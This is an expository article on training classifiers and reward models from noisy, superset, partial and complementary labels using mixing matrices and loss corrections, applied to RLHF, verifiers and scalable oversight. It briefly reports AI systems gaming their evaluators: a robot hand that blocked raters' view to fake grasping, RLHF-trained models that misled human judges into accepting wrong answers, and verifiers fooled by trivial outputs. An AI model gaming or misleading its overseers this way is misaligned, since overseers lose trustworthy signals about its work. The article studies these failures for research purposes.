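# Learning from noisy, superset and partial labels, and what it implies for training under unreliable oversight

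## Training on labels that may be wrong

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to predict an answer, called a label, from examples that already have one. In textbook theory, these labels are all correct. In practice, they often come from paid workers who work fast and outside their expertise, or from programs that make mistakes, so some are wrong, ambiguous or missing. Researchers study this problem under several names, the broadest of which is *weak supervision*. *The Weak Supervision Landscape* (Poyiadzi, Bacaicoa-Barber and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for every setting where the recorded labels are imperfect. Some of the earliest work concerned medical records, but the subject matters more now because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on judgements that people and other programs make about the models' output.

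### Classification, loss and risk

Suppose a company pays a rater to label a language model's answers as "correct", "minor error" or "serious error". The rater is not an expert in the subjects the answers cover. The company wants to use these labels to train a classifier, a program that will sort new answers automatically. A classifier maps an example *x* to one of *k* classes. In this case, *x* is a question with its answer, and *k* is 3.

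Most classifiers output a probability for each class rather than a single class, because what they can detect in an example rarely determines its class. For example, a classifier might detect only an answer's length and whether it cites a source. If 70% of short unsourced answers are correct, 20% contain a minor error and 10% contain a serious one, then the best possible output for any short unsourced answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). These numbers are the example's *class probabilities*, written η(*x*).

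A *loss* scores a prediction against the true class, with lower numbers for better predictions. The plainest version charges 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one. Training usually relies on a smoother one, the logarithmic loss: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. An output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) costs 0.36 if the answer turns out to be correct and 2.30 if it turns out to contain a serious error. The *risk* of a classifier *f* is its expected loss over all the examples it might meet,

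R(*f*) = E[ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) ],

where *y* is the true class of *x* and ℓ is the loss. Nobody can compute this, since nobody holds all the examples. The standard method, *empirical risk minimisation*, therefore adjusts the classifier until its average loss on a finite training sample is as low as possible, and counts on that average to approach the risk as the sample grows.

A classifier minimizes its expected logarithmic loss by outputting the class probabilities. This is useful if the labels are right, but a classifier trained on wrong labels learns the probabilities of the labels in the sample rather than those of the true classes.

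### Clean labels, observed labels and the unsure rater

The *clean label* of an example is its true class, which the learner should predict but may never see. The *observed label* is what the annotator or checker records. In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2015) describe the problem as predicting the clean pattern from a sample drawn from a corrupted distribution. Risk still means expected loss on clean labels, even if the training sample contains none.

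Suppose that, among answers with some shared set of features, 60% contain a serious error and 40% a minor one. The rater marks half of the serious errors as minor, because it takes expertise to see the damage, so the records show 70% minor and 30% serious. A classifier trained on these records in the ordinary way converges on those figures and labels all such answers as minor errors, which is wrong for most of them. More records from the same rater only make the estimate of the wrong figure more precise. But anyone who knows that the rater misses half of the serious errors can recover the true figure by doubling 30% to get 60%. Researchers record such knowledge in a *mixing matrix*, a table of the probability of each observed label given each true class.

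Raters can also do something other than give a wrong label. If the next answer recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, its clean label is "serious error", but the rater may only suspect a problem and be unable to tell how serious it is.

- The rater may guess and record "minor error". This is a *noisy label*, a single class that may be the wrong one.
- The rater may record "minor error or serious error". If the rater's sets always include the true class, this is a *superset label*.
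- The rater may record "correct or minor error", a set that leaves out the truth. A set of candidates that comes with no guarantee either way is a *partial label*.
- The rater may skip the answer, which then stays unlabelled.

A superset label and a partial label can look identical in the recorded data. A learner that receives the set "correct or minor error" cannot tell from the set alone whether it contains the true class. The guarantee that it does, which defines a superset label, is an assumption about the rater. Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion, as Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that some researchers use "partial label" to mean a set that always contains the true class.

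The design of the form partly determines which of these responses a dataset contains. With three classes, a rater could choose any of six sets that include at least one class but not all three, or could skip the item, which makes seven possible records. A form with three buttons and no way to skip allows only three. A rater who is unsure, and could have reported that doubt, must then guess, and the guess looks the same in the data as a label the rater was sure of.

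### How feedback trains language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to be useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this later training into three kinds, based on demonstrations, preferences and automatic checks. Each kind uses a different type of label.

In training on demonstrations, people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. The classic account, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI asked them to skip very unclear tasks, so the method allowed for missing labels from the start.

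Training on preferences asks less of people, who only have to compare. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs with a winner and a loser. From these pairs the developers train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The loss on one pair is

−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l) ),

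where *y*_w is the winner, *y*_l the loser, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) converts a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 1, for instance, corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer. This is the logarithmic loss again, on a problem with two classes ("the first is better", "the second is better") and with the contractor's choice as the observed label. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

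The contractors who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. If every pair had one right answer, and labellers made errors independently and at the same rate, this level of agreement would mean that each labeller was wrong on about 16% of pairs. Both conditions are doubtful, because some pairs may have no right answer and labellers who share a misconception can agree on a wrong one.

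*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. When they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the clean label is whatever the designers would have chosen. When they supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks, the clean label is the fact or the community's opinion. When they hold authority as a representative group, their verdict settles the question, so there is no separate clean label and disagreement among them is not error. The mathematics of wrong labels assumes that a clean label exists, so it fits extension and evidence but hardly applies to authority. A rater who sorts answers by the errors in them is supplying evidence, but one who chooses the more pleasant of two greetings may not be.

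Automatic checks remove the need for a human to judge each response. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several responses to a problem, and a *verifier* gives each one a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The training algorithm then favours the responses that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes three main types of verifier: programs that compare a final answer with an answer key, tests that run the code a model has written, and language models that act as judges. The method is cheap. A verifier's verdict can still be wrong, like any other observed label, though developers have widely assumed that the method is hard to cheat. A checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". In one audit that the survey cites,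 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Verifiers can also accept bad responses, and some judge models have approved one that consisted of a single colon.

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary classification in that the language model writes its own training examples instead of learning from a fixed set of rated answers. If a verifier wrongly accepts some kind of answer, training can therefore lead the model to produce mostly answers of that kind.

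### What survives, and at what price

For each of these kinds of feedback, we can ask which properties of the true labelling can be recovered from the observed labels, and how much extra data this takes. If the rater calls half of the serious errors minor, and that rate is known, we can correct for it and recover the true proportions. But if the rater calls *every* serious error minor, a batch with 60% serious errors and a batch with 10% produce identical records, and no amount of data will distinguish them. Recovery can also be partial. A learner might be unable to recover the class probabilities but still be able to tell which class is the most likely, which is enough for many uses.

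Van Rooyen and Williamson ask whether someone buying training data should prefer *n* clean examples or some number of noisy labels together with some number of partial ones. For corruption that a known correction can undo, they show that the guaranteed error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, as with clean data, but with a larger constant. If the constant doubles, the learner needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

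Two lines of research led to the study of training on labels that may be wrong. One began with the problem of combining reports from several fallible observers when the correct answers were unknown. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) used patient records to estimate how often each observer erred, even when the patient's true response was unavailable. This problem became common once services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let anyone hire large pools of non-expert annotators.

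The other line of work came from the mathematical theory of learning. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) credits Dana Angluin and Philip Laird with the first treatment of random label noise. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) describes a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers and noting which ones are smuggling. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag. In their model, each label is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others. No rule will then fit all the examples, so the official picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest.

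This works because the true rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, a share *q* of the total, while a rule that misjudges a share *d* of travellers disagrees with a share *q* + *d*(1 − 2*q*). The true rule therefore has fewer disagreements in the long run whenever *q* is below one half, but noise shrinks the gap from *d* to *d*(1 − 2*q*). The gap is 0.8*d* at 10% noise, 0.2*d* at 40%, and zero at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The number of examples needed to tell two frequencies apart grows with the inverse square of the gap between them, so the official with 40% noise needs about 16 times as many travellers as the one with 10%.

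This encouraging result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast it with a harsher model in which an adversary controls a share of the examples and picks the most damaging ones. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, in this harsher model, learning fails for a very wide range of problems once the adversary's share reaches the error rate that the learner is prepared to tolerate. An official who wants a rule that is 95% accurate can tolerate 40% random mistakes, given enough examples, but not 5% malicious ones. Human raters' mistakes are neither purely random nor chosen to do the most damage, so much depends on how far they are *systematic*, meaning that they recur predictably on examples of a certain kind.

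### Overseeing work that raters cannot fully judge

When crowdsourced labels were poor, a specialist could check a few of them. This becomes harder as models take on work that people struggle to evaluate. The problem of supervising such models is called *scalable oversight*. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines it as correctly rewarding desired behaviour even when people cannot judge that behaviour efficiently. Researchers have proposed remedies, such as having models debate in front of a human judge, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such a protocol in production.

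Raters get tired, and those paid per example have a reason to hurry. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) treat the resulting mistakes as fixable. They call a problem "fundamental" only if developers could overcome it solely by replacing training from human feedback with another method. They consider people's poor judgement of difficult work fundamental. In one study they cite, people checking model-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. They count a rater's limited view of the work as fixable. In their example, trainers used flat images to judge a simulated robot hand's attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object. This looked the same to the trainers as reaching for it, so every label may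 have been an honest report of what they saw.

The theory of wrong labels can apply here only if there is a correct answer that the labels can get wrong. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, from the same agenda, explicitly assumes that a model's output has a quality that is knowable in principle, although the raters may be unable to discern it and know less about the task than the model does. This assumption seems safe for computer code, since whether a program works doesn't depend on what a reader thinks of it, but it is less safe for advice or policy.

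Training can also make the labels worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The model's approval ratings went up even though its answers became no more accurate. Angluin and Laird's noise model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the rate of label errors stays fixed as the learner trains.

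## The mixing matrix: how clean labels become observed ones

If a rater's habits stay fixed while the data come in, the mixing matrix *T* describes them completely. It has a column for each true class and a row for each observed label, so the entry in row *i* and column *j* is

T_ij = P(observed label is *i* | true class is *j*).

Every column sums to 1, because the rater always leaves some record, even if it is only a blank. The rows need not sum to anything in particular. For the rater who marks half of the serious errors as minor and gets everything else right, the matrix is:

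| Observed label | True: correct | True: minor | True: serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "minor error" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "serious error" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

### From clean probabilities to observed ones

An answer with features *x* has class probabilities η(*x*). To find the probability of a given record, we add up the ways it can come about, one for each true class:

P(observed = *i* | *x*) = Σ_j P(observed = *i* | true = *j*, *x*) · P(true = *j* | *x*) = Σ_j T_ij η_j(*x*).

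The last sum is the *i*-th entry of *T*η, so the observed class probabilities are *T*η. The second equality relies on the assumption that, once we know the true class, nothing else about the example affects the record. Label errors that satisfy this assumption are called *class-conditional noise*.

Of the answers, 40% contain a minor error and 60% a serious one, so η is (0, 0.4, 0.6). Applying the matrix gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 for "minor error" and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for "serious error", the same shares as in the rater's records. A learner has to reverse this mixing to recover η.

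The layout of the matrix varies between papers. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the true classes in the rows, so it has to transpose the matrix before multiplying. Anyone who copies a matrix from a paper should check whether its rows or its columns sum to 1. With symmetric noise both do, and confusing the two layouts makes no difference, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone uses an asymmetric matrix.

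### Single labels that may be wrong

Noise is *symmetric* if the rater errs equally often on every class and is equally likely to pick either of the wrong ones. Otherwise it is *asymmetric*. Here is a symmetric rater who errs on 20% of answers, next to an asymmetric one who tends to be lenient:

| Observed label | Symmetric, true: correct | minor | serious | Asymmetric, true: correct | minor | serious |
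|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| "minor error" | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| "serious error" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The short unsourced answers have class probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The symmetric rater records them as (0.59, 0.24, 0.17), which moves every figure towards one third but keeps the classes in the same order. The lenient rater records them as (0.70, 0.24, 0.06). The share marked "correct" is exactly right, but only because two kinds of mistake cancel. Out of every 100 answers, 7 flawed ones are marked correct and 7 correct ones are marked as minor errors. A company that checked only the share marked "correct" would find nothing wrong, even though the recorded rate of serious errors is 6% and the true rate is 10%.

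*Proper losses for learning from partial labels* (Cid-Sueiro, 2012) describes one intermediate case, in which each class has its own error rate but its errors are split evenly among the other classes. Poyiadzi and colleagues reserve the term "class-conditional" for asymmetric noise. In its broader sense, the term covers all these matrices, because in each of them the chance of an error depends only on the true class.

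### Sets of candidates

If the form lets a rater tick several classes, the matrix needs a row for every possible set. Three classes make seven non-empty sets, and ten classes make 1,023. Van Rooyen and Williamson describe a simple model of superset labels in which the true class is always in the set and each wrong class joins it independently, with the same probability. With three classes and a probability of 0.3, the rater records the true class alone with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, the true class plus one given wrong class with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and all three classes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

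A partial label is not guaranteed to include the true class. In the right half of the table below, the rater still includes each wrong class with probability 0.3, but includes the true class only 90% of the time.

| Observed set | Superset, true: correct | minor | serious | Partial, true: correct | minor | serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.441 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| minor | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.441 | 0.021 |
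| serious | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.441 |
| correct or minor | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.009 |
| correct or serious | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.189 | 0.009 | 0.189 |
| minor or serious | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.009 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| all three | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| nothing ticked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

The guarantee consists of the zeros in the first six rows of the left half, which let a learner rule out a class completely. Suppose the rater records "correct or minor error" for one of the answers with class probabilities (0, 0.4, 0.6). If this is a superset label, the answer certainly contains a minor error. If it is a partial label, there is still a 1 in 15 chance that the error is serious.

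The row for "all three" has the same entry in every column, so an "all three" record carries no information about the class. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave this row out and treat it separately, so their matrices have 2^*k* − 2 rows where other presentations have 2^*k* − 1. Without the row, the remaining superset entries have to increase to 0.54 and 0.23 for the columns to sum to 1.

Independent ticking is only one model of superset labels. Cid-Sueiro considers a rater who records the truth and at most one other class. Chiang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning*, list a setting where every set containing the truth, except the set of all classes, is equally likely. With three classes, the truth alone and each of the two pairs that include it then have probability one third. A superset label must contain the truth, so the mixing matrix has zeros for sets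 that omit it, but the other entries depend on how often the rater hedges and between which classes.

### One name for two kinds of set

Much of the literature uses "partial label" for the left half of that table. Cour, Sapp and Taskar did so in 2011, and Wang, Niu and Sugiyama still do in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), where the basic assumption of partial-label learning is that the true label lies in the candidate set. Cid-Sueiro noted in 2012 that several authors made this assumption, but used the same term without it. Poyiadzi and colleagues gave the two cases separate names.

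Older papers call superset labels "ambiguous labels" or "multiple labels". *Consistency of Losses for Learning from Weak Labels* (Cid-Sueiro, García-García and Santos-Rodríguez, 2014) defines a "weak label" as a set of labels that probably includes the true one, whereas Poyiadzi and colleagues call any imperfect label weak. The surest way to tell what a paper means is to look for the assumption itself, which authors usually write as *y* ∈ *S*.

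Treating labels that may omit the true class as superset labels does more harm than the reverse mistake. A method built for superset labels gives no probability to classes outside the set, so if the set omits the true class, the method trains the classifier to rule that class out. A method that allows for omissions can still handle superset labels, because they are the special case in which omissions have probability zero.

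### Blanks, lone positives and exclusions

A rater who may skip answers adds a "no label" row to the matrix. In *positive-unlabelled* data, only one class ever receives a label. Poyiadzi and colleagues mention medical records, which list the diseases doctors have found but don't rule out others. The left half of the next table describes a rater who labels accurately but skips harder cases more often. The right half describes one who reports only serious errors and notices half of them.

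| Observed label | Skips, true: correct | minor | serious | Positive-unlabelled, true: correct | minor | serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "minor error" | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "serious error" | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| no label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The rater on the left never records a wrong class, but the labelled answers are still not representative. With class probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 17% of answers stay blank, and serious errors make up 7% of the labelled answers, compared with 10% of all answers. Cid-Sueiro warns that discarding imperfectly labelled examples generally introduces this kind of bias. In the right half, the columns for correct answers and minor errors are identical, so no number of records could separate these two classes. The usual treatment merges them into a single negative class.

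A *complementary label* names a class to which the example does not belong. If every wrong class is equally likely to be the one named, each has probability 1/(*k* − 1), or 0.5 with three classes. The right half of this table shows a rater who prefers to rule out whatever is furthest from the truth:

| Observed label | Uniform, true: correct | minor | serious | Biased, true: correct | minor | serious |
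|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not correct" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "not minor" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "not serious" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

For class probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the uniform matrix gives (0.15, 0.40, 0.45). The class that the rater excludes least often is then the most likely one, so a learner can find it by counting. The biased matrix gives (0.19, 0.08, 0.73), which makes "not minor" the rarest record even though most of these answers are correct, so counting alone picks the wrong class.

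"Not serious" means the same as the candidate set "correct or minor error", so an accurate complementary label is a superset label containing every class but one. Wang and colleagues also define multiple complementary labels, which exclude several classes at once and are equivalent to candidate sets of the remaining classes.

When there are many classes, an exclusion carries little information, because "not a truck" rules out only one class in a hundred. Mai and colleagues deliberately biased the matrix to make exclusions more informative. In the idealised version of their method, each class has a fixed menu of four wrong labels, and a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, picks one for each image. With 100 classes, each label appears on four menus on average, so a learner that knows the matrix can narrow the true class to about four candidates from a single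 exclusion. The practical version cannot sort images by true class, so it gives a menu to each cluster of similar-looking images. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 6% with uniform exclusions to 46%. Most of the gain came from restricting the model's choice of labels, rather than from the model's own biases.

### Several raters, and errors in sequence

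When several people label the same answers, each has their own mixing matrix. Suppose one rater marks half of the serious errors as minor and a more experienced rater marks a tenth of them as minor. If their mistakes are independent given the true class, the probabilities multiply, so both call a serious error minor 5% of the time, and they disagree on about half of the serious errors. Two raters with three labels each can produce nine pairs of labels, so one matrix with nine rows and three columns describes their joint behavior. Raters who share a misconception also have a nine-row matrix, but their separate matrices are not enough to determine it.

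Errors can also pile up in sequence. A rater with matrix *T*₁ records a label, and a second process with matrix *T*₂ then alters it, perhaps during transcription. Adding up over the intermediate label *m* gives

P(final = *i* | true = *j*) = Σ_m P(final = *i* | intermediate = *m*) · P(intermediate = *m* | true = *j*) = (*T*₂*T*₁)_ij.

The combined matrix is the product of the two, with the later step on the left. This requires the later step to depend only on the label it receives, not on the true class or the example.

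The order in which errors are introduced can change the mixing matrix. If the rater marks half of the serious errors as minor and a transcriber then makes symmetric mistakes on 20% of labels, the column for serious errors goes from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.10, 0.45, 0.45). If the symmetric mistakes came first, the column would be (0.10, 0.50, 0.40).

The two matrices need not have the same shape. A rater may first choose a single class, which is wrong 20% of the time, and then hedge by adding each other class with probability 0.3. The first step produces a noisy label, and the second applies the superset matrix to it. The resulting set omits the truth with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so it is a partial label. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove that the product of two such matrices is at least as corrupt as either factor, by their measure of corruption. A later step that uses only the labels cannot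 restore information lost in an earlier one.

### What one matrix leaves out

Poyiadzi and colleagues define each setting in the field by its answers to nine multiple-choice questions. Two concern the true classes: how many there are, and whether an example can belong to more than one. Four concern the annotators: how many there are, whether they can skip an example, whether they can state their degree of confidence, and whether they can name several candidate labels. The last three are whether labels belong to single examples or to groups, whether error rates vary by class, and whether they vary by example.

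The matrix has a column for each true class, a row for each permitted record, and entries set by the pattern of errors across classes. It can't represent labels for groups in this form. A rater might report only whether any of ten answers contains a serious error, a setting called *multiple-instance learning* that began with predicting the activity of drugs. Or the rater might report how many of the ten fall into each class, which is *learning from label proportions*. In both cases the record depends on all ten true classes, so we can't write a column for a single answer's class. A matrix for the whole batch would need 59,049 columns, one for each way of labelling ten answers. When the rater reports counts, only 66 sets of counts are possible, so the great majority of these columns would be duplicates. Van Rooyen and Williamson accordingly list both settings among the problems that are not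 *reconstructible*, meaning that no linear operation undoes the corruption.

When error rates vary with the example, each example needs its own matrix, which Cid-Sueiro's formula allows. Using an average matrix instead can give badly wrong estimates. For example, a rater might miss 10% of serious errors in history and 90% in medicine. If the true rate of serious errors in history is 60%, the recorded rate will be 54%. Correcting for an assumed miss rate of 50% would double that to 108%, which is impossible.

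Stated confidence also fits awkwardly into a mixing matrix, because "70% sure" is a number on a continuous scale rather than one of a short list of possible records. Chiang and Sugiyama put such settings in a separate category.

### General frameworks

Cid-Sueiro (2012) described the whole problem with a "mixing probability matrix" and asked which matrices still let a learner estimate the class probabilities. Van Rooyen and Williamson arrived at the same matrix from statistical decision theory in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (journal version, 2018). They started from *Markov kernels*, rules that assign to each input a probability distribution over outputs. When there are finitely many inputs and outputs, a kernel is a matrix whose columns sum to 1, and applying one kernel after another is matrix multiplication. This let them compare noisy, missing and candidate-set labels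 on one scale.

Later frameworks widened the scope. Chiang and Sugiyama cover fifteen settings, including some in which the matrix mixes groups of examples instead of labels. For example, a researcher may collect one sample of known positives and another from the whole population. The matrix then describes how much of each class each sample contains, because no labels have been hidden. *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems* (Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson, 2023) extends the use of Markov kernels from labels to the whole learning problem.

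Other frameworks build on expectation-maximisation, the algorithm that Dawid and Skene applied to patient records. *Imprecise Label Learning* (Chen, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats the clean label as a hidden variable. It alternates between using the current classifier to compute the probability of each clean label given the recorded label, and training the classifier with these probabilities as targets. Suppose the classifier outputs probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for "correct", "minor error" and "serious error", and the recorded label is the superset "correct or minor error". The algorithm sets the probability of "serious error" to zero and rescales the others, giving (0.78, 0.22, 0).

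This calculation uses no table of set probabilities, which makes the method easy to apply but leaves an assumption unstated. The rescaling is right only if the rater is equally likely to record the set whichever of its members is true, as with the equal entries of 0.21 in the superset matrix. If the rater records the set for 40% of minor errors but only 10% of correct answers, the right targets are 0.47 for "correct" and 0.53 for "minor error", which makes "minor error" the more likely class instead of "correct". For noisy labels, by contrast, the framework includes a model of the noise, which the algorithm can learn along with the classifier.

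Expectation-maximisation also works for groups, because the hidden variable can be the labelling of a whole batch. If each of three answers has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and the rater reports that at least one of them does, the chance for each rises to 37%. But a batch can have too many possible labellings to list. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (GLWS; Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids listing them by turning each kind of record into a *finite automaton*, a simple device that reads labels one at a time and moves between a few states. For "at least one serious error" it needs two states, one for before the first serious error and one for after it. The computation then takes time proportional to the length of the batch. *FastBUS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these automata, which someone must design for each kind of record, with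 one shared network, and reports speed-ups of up to 480 times.

Writing down the matrix makes the developer state how the rater behaves, and it can reveal before any training that the records will never separate two classes. Expectation-maximisation handles datasets that combine several kinds of record more easily. But it improves a classifier gradually from its starting point, and it returns an answer even when the records don't determine one. With the rater who reports only serious errors, it would still divide the remaining answers into "correct" and "minor error", and the division would depend on the classifier's initial settings and built-in tendencies rather than on anything the rater recorded.

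## What can be recovered when the mixing matrix is known

A company that knows its rater's mixing matrix can undo the mixing, at least on average, if *T* has a *left inverse*. This is a matrix *R* for which *RT* = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying the observed class probabilities by *R* then gives *RT*η = η, and *T* counts as reconstructible. For the rater who marks half of the serious errors as minor, *R* is:

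| Recovered class | Observed: "correct" | "minor error" | "serious error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| minor | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| serious | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The bottom row doubles the recorded share of serious errors, as before, and the middle row subtracts the serious errors mislabelled as minor from the recorded share of minor errors.

### Correcting the loss

Applying *R* directly to observed shares works badly on small samples, because *R* contains negative numbers. A batch of only serious errors should split evenly between "minor" and "serious" records. If chance makes the split 45 to 55, the correction returns −10% minor errors and 110% serious ones. Cid-Sueiro and colleagues point out that with candidate sets, the learner would also have to estimate the probability of every possible set first, which may be infeasible when there are many classes.

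The usual approach therefore puts the correction into the loss. Let ℓ(*j*, *f*) be the loss of a prediction *f* when the true class is *j*. The corrected loss for an observed label *i* is a weighted sum of these ordinary losses, with the weights taken from column *i* of *R*:

ℓ_R(*i*, *f*) = Σ_j R_ji ℓ(*j*, *f*).

For an example with class probabilities η, the observed label is *i* with probability (*T*η)_i. The expected corrected loss is therefore

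Σ_i (*T*η)_i ℓ_R(*i*, *f*) = Σ_j (*RT*η)_j ℓ(*j*, *f*) = Σ_j η_j ℓ(*j*, *f*),

which is the expected loss on clean labels. The corrected loss is *unbiased*: the equality holds for every prediction, good or bad, and for every η.

Suppose the company simplifies its form to two buttons, "flawed" and "correct". The rater passes 30% of flawed answers as correct and marks 10% of correct answers as flawed. Inverting the matrix gives these weights:

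| Observed label | Probability if truly flawed | Probability if truly correct | Weight on ℓ(flawed, *f*) | Weight on ℓ(correct, *f*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "flawed" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| "correct" | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.17 | 1.17 |

The corrected loss for an answer recorded as "flawed" is therefore 1.5 times the loss for a flawed answer minus 0.5 times the loss for a correct one. If the answer really is flawed, the expected weight on the "flawed" loss is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and the expected weight on the "correct" loss is −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0. The negative weight on the "correct" loss cancels what the 30% of wrong records would otherwise add. If the answer is actually correct, the expected weights are 0 on the "flawed" loss and 1 on the "correct" loss.

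*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, gives the two-class formula, and van Rooyen and Williamson extended it to every reconstructible matrix. The same algebra applies to preference labels and to a verifier's rewards. *Adapting supervised classification algorithms to arbitrary weak label scenarios*, by Perelló-Nieto, Santos-Rodríguez and Cid-Sueiro (2017), calls the weights *virtual labels*, because training code can use (1.5, −0.5) as its target instead of (1, 0). It also warns that standard code for the logarithmic loss assumes that targets sum to 1. Virtual labels always do if *T* is square, but may not if *T* has more rows than columns.

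A matrix with more rows than columns also has many left inverses. For the rater whose superset labels include each wrong class with probability 0.3, one valid correction keeps only the records where the rater names a single class and multiplies their loss by 1/0.49, which discards 51% of the data. Another, from *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama, 2021), uses every record. It gives a pair such as "correct or minor error" a weight of 1.14 on each of its members and −1.29 on the excluded class. Both corrections are unbiased, so theory alone doesn't settle the choice. In experiments, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues found that the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse (*T*ᵀ*T*)⁻¹*T*ᵀ, a standard choice, works well.

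Some corrections work for raters with different mixing matrices. If a rater of three classes never ticks all three, and is equally likely to add either wrong class, then a ticked pair can be given a virtual label of 1 for each ticked class and −1 for the other, however often the rater ticks two. The labels for the two possible pairs average to 0 on each wrong class and 1 on the true one. Cid-Sueiro and colleagues recommend such virtual labels because they require knowing only the form of the matrix, not its entries.

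Unbiasedness is useful for testing as well as for training. If 20% of labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random, and a classifier disagrees with 26% of the labels on fresh answers, its true error rate is about (0.26 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40) = 10%. This calculation requires no clean labels, as long as the 20% figure is right.

### Correcting the prediction

A developer can also leave the labels alone and apply *T* to the classifier's output. If the classifier gives an answer a 20% chance of being flawed, the rater should mark it "flawed" with probability 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 22%. Training then scores this 22%, and not the original 20%, against the rater's record. For an output *q* and an observed label *i*, the loss is

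−log (*Tq*)_i.

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) named this method *forward correction* and the version that uses the inverse *backward correction*. Forward correction works because the expected logarithmic loss is lowest when *Tq* equals the observed probabilities *T*η. If *T* is reconstructible, the two are equal only when *q* = η.

This guarantee is weaker than unbiasedness because it covers only the best possible prediction. If a classifier is too simple to output η, training it with the forward loss on noisy labels may produce a different classifier from training on clean labels. The average forward loss on noisy labels also does not estimate the clean loss of an imperfect classifier.

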